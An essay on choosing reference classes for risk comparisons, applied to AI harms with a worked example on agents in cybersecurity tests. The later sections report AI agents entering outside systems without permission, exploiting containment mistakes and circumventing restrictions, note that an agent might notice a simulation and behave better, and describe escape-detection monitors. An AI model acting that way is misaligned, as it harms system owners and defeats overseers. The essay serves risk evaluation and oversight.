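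We can also check whether the speaker uses the same class for other risks. Someone who says that ChatGPT should be withdrawn because Panera withdrew its lemonade after two deaths should apply that standard to other products with a billion users. Likewise, someone who excuses chatbot deaths because society accepts road deaths should also excuse a medicine or a toy that kills as many people. A speaker who refuses may have a good reason, since a toy may differ in ways that matter, but they should be able to name the difference.

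In *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, Sandman (1993) suggests that people making a risk comparison ask themselves whether they would find it useful or irritating if someone else made it to them. He also asks whether the comparison looks self-serving, and whether it tries to settle in advance what risk other people should accept. An AI executive could try this by imagining a rival using the same comparison to defend its own product.

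None of these signs shows that a comparison is wrong. The pretend lawyers in the cab experiment had a motive to use the base rate, and they were right to use it. Waymo's researchers had a motive to find that other studies had confused crashes with crashed vehicles, and those studies had. MacCoun (1998) describes a norm of science called universalism, under which people judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of who made it. Considering motives also doesn't help to decide between two sides that both have one. AI companies profit from reassuring people, while some of their critics have lawsuits to win or rival products to sell.

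When we can't check a comparison, the motive of whoever made it should affect how much it persuades us. Suppose we think a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each reference class leads to the right answer 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. If a neutral analyst checks one class and reports that the system looks safe, the chance that it is safe rises to 70 percent. If the company could have checked up to three classes and stopped at the first reassuring one, the same report raises the chance only to 60 percent, because a dangerous system would get at least one reassuring result 66 percent of the time. But if the company reports that the system looks dangerous, all three classes must have indicated danger, and the chance that it is dangerous is 93 percent.

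## How can evaluators and forecasters make the choice explicit?

To discount a company's reassuring result by the right amount, readers need to know how many reference classes the company could have tried, but few risk reports include this number. Railway planners and political forecasters have more experience choosing reference classes deliberately, and researchers have tested how well this works.

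### How planners use reference classes

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped write a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member of his team wrote down a guess of how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall similar teams at the same stage. He said that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the result. The expert had known about the other teams but ignored them when he made his own guess.

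Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that neglecting records of similar past cases is perhaps the main source of error in forecasting. Their remedy, reference class forecasting, became a procedure for large construction projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its three steps. The planner picks a class of finished projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project within that distribution. The planner doesn't try to foresee particular events such as strikes or floods.

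For costs, the result is an "uplift", a percentage added to the original estimate. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites Flyvbjerg's figures for railways, where an uplift of 40 percent gives an even chance of staying within budget and 68 percent gives a 90 percent chance. A railway estimated to cost £1 billion would therefore need a budget of £1.4 billion for the first or £1.68 billion for the second. Both uplifts come from past projects, but the government must decide how much risk of an overrun to accept.

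Consultants applied the method to a planned tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. The existing estimate was £320 million, including a 25 percent allowance for surprises. The consultants calculated that £357 million would give an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million an 80 percent chance. They warned that both figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects closer to construction. The tram opened in 2014, three years late, and cost about £628 million in 2004 prices.

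Planners can allow for differences like this in a final step. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), they should ask whether the project is more or less risky than the class, and depart from the class only if they have "very robust, reliable and clear evidence". Without that condition, planners could use the final step to bring back all their original optimism.

### Has it made forecasts more accurate?

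Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found an average overrun of 5 percent among 39 transport projects approved after that, compared with 38 percent in an earlier Treasury study. The British planners aimed for a 50 percent chance of staying within budget, and 62 percent of the projects stayed within it. American planners, who used a different method, aimed for 70 percent, but only 53 percent of their 68 projects stayed within budget. The American projects missed their target by too much for chance to be a plausible explanation, though the British projects may have beaten theirs by luck.

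These results probably overstate the benefit. The 38 percent came from a study of many kinds of public project, while Park looked only at transport. Park also left out cancelled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete. A bigger budget also reduces the overrun even if the project costs as much as before. Individual British projects still ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over, so the method corrected the average error without showing which projects would miss their budgets.

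Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers and found mixed results. Most comparisons favoured the method, but in one it outperformed the alternatives only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. A long case study of a Danish megaproject found no improvement. In a study of 57 hydropower projects, the method screened out some loss-making dams but also some worthwhile ones.

### Teaching people to use comparison classes

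The evidence on training comes mainly from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to less than an hour of training on comparison classes, base rates and common biases. Trained forecasters scored 6 to 12 percent better than untrained ones, depending on the year. In the final year, trained forecasters also labelled the reasoning behind their forecasts, and the forecasts they labelled as using a comparison class were more accurate. That may be partly because people use a comparison class when the question has a good one.

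A later analysis, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones in the last three seasons. The trained group used more statistical reasoning in their written explanations, but the two groups were almost equally accurate. The earlier, more encouraging results included returning forecasters and excluded anyone who had answered 30 or fewer questions in a year, so training may help only those who practise.

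In a separate experiment, *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) found that about 30 minutes of training improved accuracy by 0.56 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average trained forecaster did better than about 71 percent of untrained ones. The control group had read popular articles about forecasting, so the effect wasn't just from thinking about the subject. Training probably helps, but telling people once to look for a base rate can't be relied on to improve their accuracy.

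### How much of this applies to AI?

The tournament questions covered events such as missile tests and no-fly zones, and most had answers within months. Forecasts about many AI harms are much harder to check. Flyvbjerg also accepts that the method can miss outcomes outside all precedent, and that it is harder to choose a class for an unfamiliar technology. He expects it to help most with projects that are new to their planners but use well-known technology, such as a city's first tram. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are a new technology.

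Planners also know which way to correct their estimates, because large projects usually cost more than expected. Nobody has shown that estimates of AI risk usually err in one direction. Developers have reasons to understate the risk and some critics have reasons to overstate it, so there is no standard correction to apply.

The evidence therefore supports using reference classes for AI harms that happen often enough to be counted, such as agents breaking rules during tests. It gives much less support for using them to estimate the chance of extinction. Cantarelli and colleagues mention a proposal to forecast the cost of fusion power plants, which don't exist yet, from the costs of other projects that are similarly new and complex. AI forecasters could try a similar approach, but two equally new technologies may cause harm in completely different ways.

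### Say which method you mean

A forecaster can also hide the choice of class by using the term "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed eight things that people called the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and finding an idea too weird to believe. One forecasting model was on both this list and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved reference classes.

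Kokotajlo worried mainly that these other methods were getting undeserved credibility from the research on reference classes. Someone who says that an AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset, or may just feel that the idea sounds like science fiction. He advised people to drop the phrase permanently and name the method they used. He also distinguished a reference class from an analogy, which rests on fewer or less similar cases. By that standard, Robin Hanson's series of jumps in economic growth is an analogy.

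One reviewer of the post objected that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", and nobody proposes giving those up. The reviewer found the distinction between outside and inside views useful and thought people should just pause to consider whether they could be more specific. Kokotajlo called this milder advice sensible but stood by his stricter rule. Another reader thought the two lists reflected a real difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. The milder advice seems good enough for conversation, but the stricter rule is better in a written risk assessment, where naming the method takes only a few words and lets readers check it.

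Even people who do mean reference classes may have several to choose from. *Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim, 2020) uses the example of predicting how long North Korea's leader will live. A forecaster could look at North Korean men of the leader's age, at his family, or at dictators. The class of dictators who run small nuclear powers, and who know that Libya's leader was killed after giving up his nuclear programme, has only one member. Each choice depends on a view about what is likely to kill him. Manheim, who has competed as a superforecaster, recommends using several such models instead of searching for the correct class.

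Readers replied that this leaves the hardest part unsolved. One argued that a simple average would give too much influence to poor models and to models that nearly duplicate each other. Another noted that the possible classes are unlimited and that the first ones we think of reflect our own experience, so we should be less certain of the result. A third thought that the post didn't really solve the problem, and offered $100 to anyone who could.

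Manheim answered that weights are better than nothing, but that a good causal model helps more. For example, if share prices move randomly, a forecaster should look at how much similar shares fluctuate, and the exact choice of shares matters less. This is good advice when such a model exists. For AI agents, we understand only some of the causes. We can use those to divide the problem into steps, but we still need weights when several classes fit the same step.

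### A procedure for recording the choice

An evaluator can put these lessons into practice by writing a short record in the following order.

1. State the decision and what the comparison is for: forecasting harm, comparing the AI system with what it replaces, judging whether the risk is tolerable, or choosing rules.
2. Fix the outcome and the exposure, for instance with the fill-in question that Mengesha and colleagues used for chatbots.
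3. List rival classes before looking up their base rates. Include one that a critic of your likely conclusion would choose.
4. Give a reason for each class, its main difference from the new case, and a weight.
5. Look up the base rates and adjust them for known differences, with evidence for each adjustment.
6. Report the result under every class, as well as any combined estimate.
7. Say what evidence would change the classes or their weights.

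The third step matters most when the evaluator has a preferred answer, because it prevents them from stopping at the first class that gives that answer. Someone who has already written down three classes has to report all three results. This safeguard is imperfect because an expert often knows the rough base rates before looking them up, so it helps to have a second person, who doesn't know which answer the first would prefer, add to the list. The RAVE checklist imposes similar discipline on studies of driverless cars, but most AI harms lack the natural benchmark that driverless cars have.

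If several classes remain plausible, the evaluator can combine them in a weighted mixture:

estimate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here each r is a class's adjusted base rate, and each w is its weight, which is the evaluator's probability that the class is the right guide. The weights add up to one. In partial pooling, the weights depend instead on the amount of data.

When base rates are very different, the highest one usually accounts for most of the weighted average, as with the averages for extinction. Suppose an evaluator gives 90 percent of the weight to a class with a rate of one harm per million uses, and 10 percent to a class with a rate of 1,000 per million. The weighted average is about 101 per million, and almost all of it comes from the class that the evaluator thinks is probably wrong. Readers should check the reasons for that 10 percent first.

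If people disagree about the weights, they can each give a minimum and a maximum for every class. The highest estimate comes from setting every class to its lowest minimum, then giving the remaining weight to the class with the highest rate until it reaches its highest maximum, then to the class with the next highest rate, and so on. The lowest estimate comes from the same steps, but starting with the class with the lowest rate and working up. If people can't agree on any limits, the range runs from the lowest class rate to the highest.

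### AI agents that entered outside systems

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic, which reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

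In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that a further check of recent internal tests using its own containment tools found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. Models did exploit various mistakes in how the containment was set up, but without compromising any outside system.

In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that the agents had been told to hack and simply hacked the wrong targets. Gyges proposes making companies watch their agents, as we do with "airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants". This comparison may be a good argument for supervision, but it includes no base rates, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents will hack the wrong targets again. Gyges also points out that there had been no big incident since July, but even if big incidents happened twice a year on average, there would be about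 an even chance of going four months without one.

Suppose a developer uses a record to help decide whether to run 10,000 cybersecurity tests with live internet access over the next three months. The comparison is meant to forecast how many runs will involve the agent entering an outside system without the owner's permission. The developer decides beforehand to go ahead only if it expects fewer than one such run.

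Since all the planned tests will have internet access, the relevant exposure is the number of past runs with an open connection. Using the total number of runs could be very misleading. Suppose only 1,000 of 141,000 past runs had an open connection, and the agent entered an outside system in 10 of them. The rate is one in 14,100 across all runs, but one in 100 among the runs where the agent had the opportunity.

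Rates per response cause a similar problem. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about its earlier Mythos Preview model, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses. If each response carried a 0.01 percent risk, circumvention would occur in about 2 percent of 200-response runs.

The developer lists three classes. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the rates are per 10,000 runs or equivalent jobs.

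| Class | Reason to use it | Main difference | Base rate | Adjusted rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee misconduct: security testers who exceed their authorisation | The agent went beyond the limits of its task | Employees can lose their jobs or be prosecuted | 20 | 8 | 30% |
| Software faults: automated tools that reach the wrong system | A mistake in the set-up gave the agent access | Ordinary tools don't look for ways around a barrier | 2 | 0.8 | 50% |
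| Industrial near misses: processes that pass a safety limit without serious harm | A safeguard failed | Machinery doesn't pursue goals | 100 | 100 | 20% |

The adjusted rates allow for a new safeguard. Anthropic has built software that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. Suppose that similar software stops 60 percent of unauthorised entries in the developer's own trials. The developer cuts the first two rates by 60 percent but leaves the third unchanged, because factories already have automatic cut-offs and reducing that rate would count the same kind of protection twice.

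The weighted mixture is 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 100, or 22.8 unauthorised entries. If reviewers would accept a weight of 20 to 50 percent for employee misconduct, 30 to 70 percent for software faults, and 5 to 30 percent for near misses, the estimate could be anywhere from about 8 to 33. The developer should report that range and the result under each class alone (8, 0.8 and 100). Only the software class alone gives a figure below one, so the reviewers can agree to stop the tests without agreeing on the weights.

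The near-miss class accounts for 20 of the 22.8 expected entries, but it may not belong in this mixture because it is better suited to showing how often a failed safeguard leads to serious harm, which is a later step. Removing it and scaling the other two weights up to total 100 percent would lower the estimate to 3.5. If industry had one serious accident for every 300 near misses, the same ratio here would mean that 3.5 entries every three months led to a serious accident about once every 21 years. The ratio could be much worse for a skilled agent, which might do more damage once inside a system.

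### Letting the agent's own record change the weights

Suppose the developer keeps all three classes but has a record of 2,000 earlier runs with internet access and the same safeguards, in which one unauthorised entry occurred. The expected number of entries in those runs is 1.6 under the employee class, 0.16 under the software class and 20 under the near-miss class. The developer can update the weights with Bayes' rule by multiplying each one by the probability of exactly one entry if that class were right, then rescaling the weights to add up to one.

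The probabilities are about 32 percent for the employee class, 14 percent for the software class and almost zero for the near-miss class. The new weights are 59 percent, 41 percent and almost zero, which lowers the estimate from 22.8 to 5.0. A fairly short record of the agent's own behaviour can therefore eliminate a class that people might otherwise argue about for months.

The developer should change the weights more cautiously than this calculation suggests, because it treats each class as having one exact rate, although security testers at different firms surely behave differently. It also assumes that runs are independent. If one mistake opened 50 runs to the internet, those runs are closer to one observation than to 50 for estimating how often such mistakes happen.

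The developer can also say in advance what would change its decision. If the agent completed 6,000 more runs without an unauthorised entry, the estimate would fall to about 0.9, just below the limit. The developer could carry out those runs on a simulated internet, where no outsider would be at risk. But the agent might notice the simulation and behave better than on the real internet, so the developer would have to decide beforehand how much to count those runs. It should also say how much of the old record it will keep if it replaces the model.

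### Who should choose when the evaluator has a stake?

A company can follow all seven steps and still choose classes and weights that suit it. Flyvbjerg thought reference classes had little potential to help where people understate costs for political or financial reasons, but Kahneman told Park that they could reduce deliberate bias too, as long as independent agencies checked the estimates. Park's British results partly support Kahneman's view, because promoters of public projects have strong reasons to understate costs.

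A fixed correction can also create a new way to cheat. Cantarelli and colleagues report that sponsors may submit lower estimates because they know the government will add an uplift later. An AI developer could lower its incident rate by running thousands of trivial tests. If 100,000 serious tests produced 10 incidents, adding 100,000 harmless tests would halve the rate without making any serious test safer. An outside reviewer therefore has to check the incident counts and the exposure as well as the choice of class.

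The British transport department commissioned researchers to set cost uplifts for each type of project, so promoters didn't calculate their own. A regulator or standards body could do the same for common AI harms by publishing acceptable classes and their base rates. Developers would supply their own records and could argue for adjustments. Outside reviewers could add a class, but neither they nor developers could remove one just because they disliked the result. Critics should also have to state their classes and weights, since they may have a stake in the result too.

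*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is a partial precedent. It concludes that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe is very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Outside review would be even more useful if it began before the developer had looked up any base rates, because a reviewer could then propose a reference class without seeming to attack a finished conclusion.

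### What does the procedure cost?

Finding reliable numbers for the record can take much longer than writing it. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls finding past projects with valid data the hardest and most time-consuming part of reference class forecasting. Park needed help from the US Department of Transportation to obtain financial plans for American projects. In Britain, the original records of the earlier projects were gone because the government keeps such files for only about six years.

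The same problems would affect the AI agent example. Employers rarely publish how often their security testers break the rules, and software companies may not want rivals to know about their faults. Developers could at least keep their own test logs, including those from uneventful runs, which are needed to calculate a rate. For each run, they would need to record whether it had internet access, which safeguards were active and which version of the model it used.

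Caution can also prevent useful work. The hydropower study suggests that a demanding procedure will sometimes stop a useful project, and an AI developer that cancels realistic tests may not discover a dangerous ability before release. In the example, the developer should therefore compare the expected harm to outsiders with what it would lose by using a simulation.

Once an evaluator has listed the reference classes, rough guesses at the lowest and highest rates may be enough to show that every class leads to the same decision. If a coding assistant can only suggest changes that a programmer must approve, the analysis may need only half a page. Better data is worth collecting when the classes lead to different decisions and a mistake would have serious consequences, as when a developer is about to give thousands of agents access to the internet.
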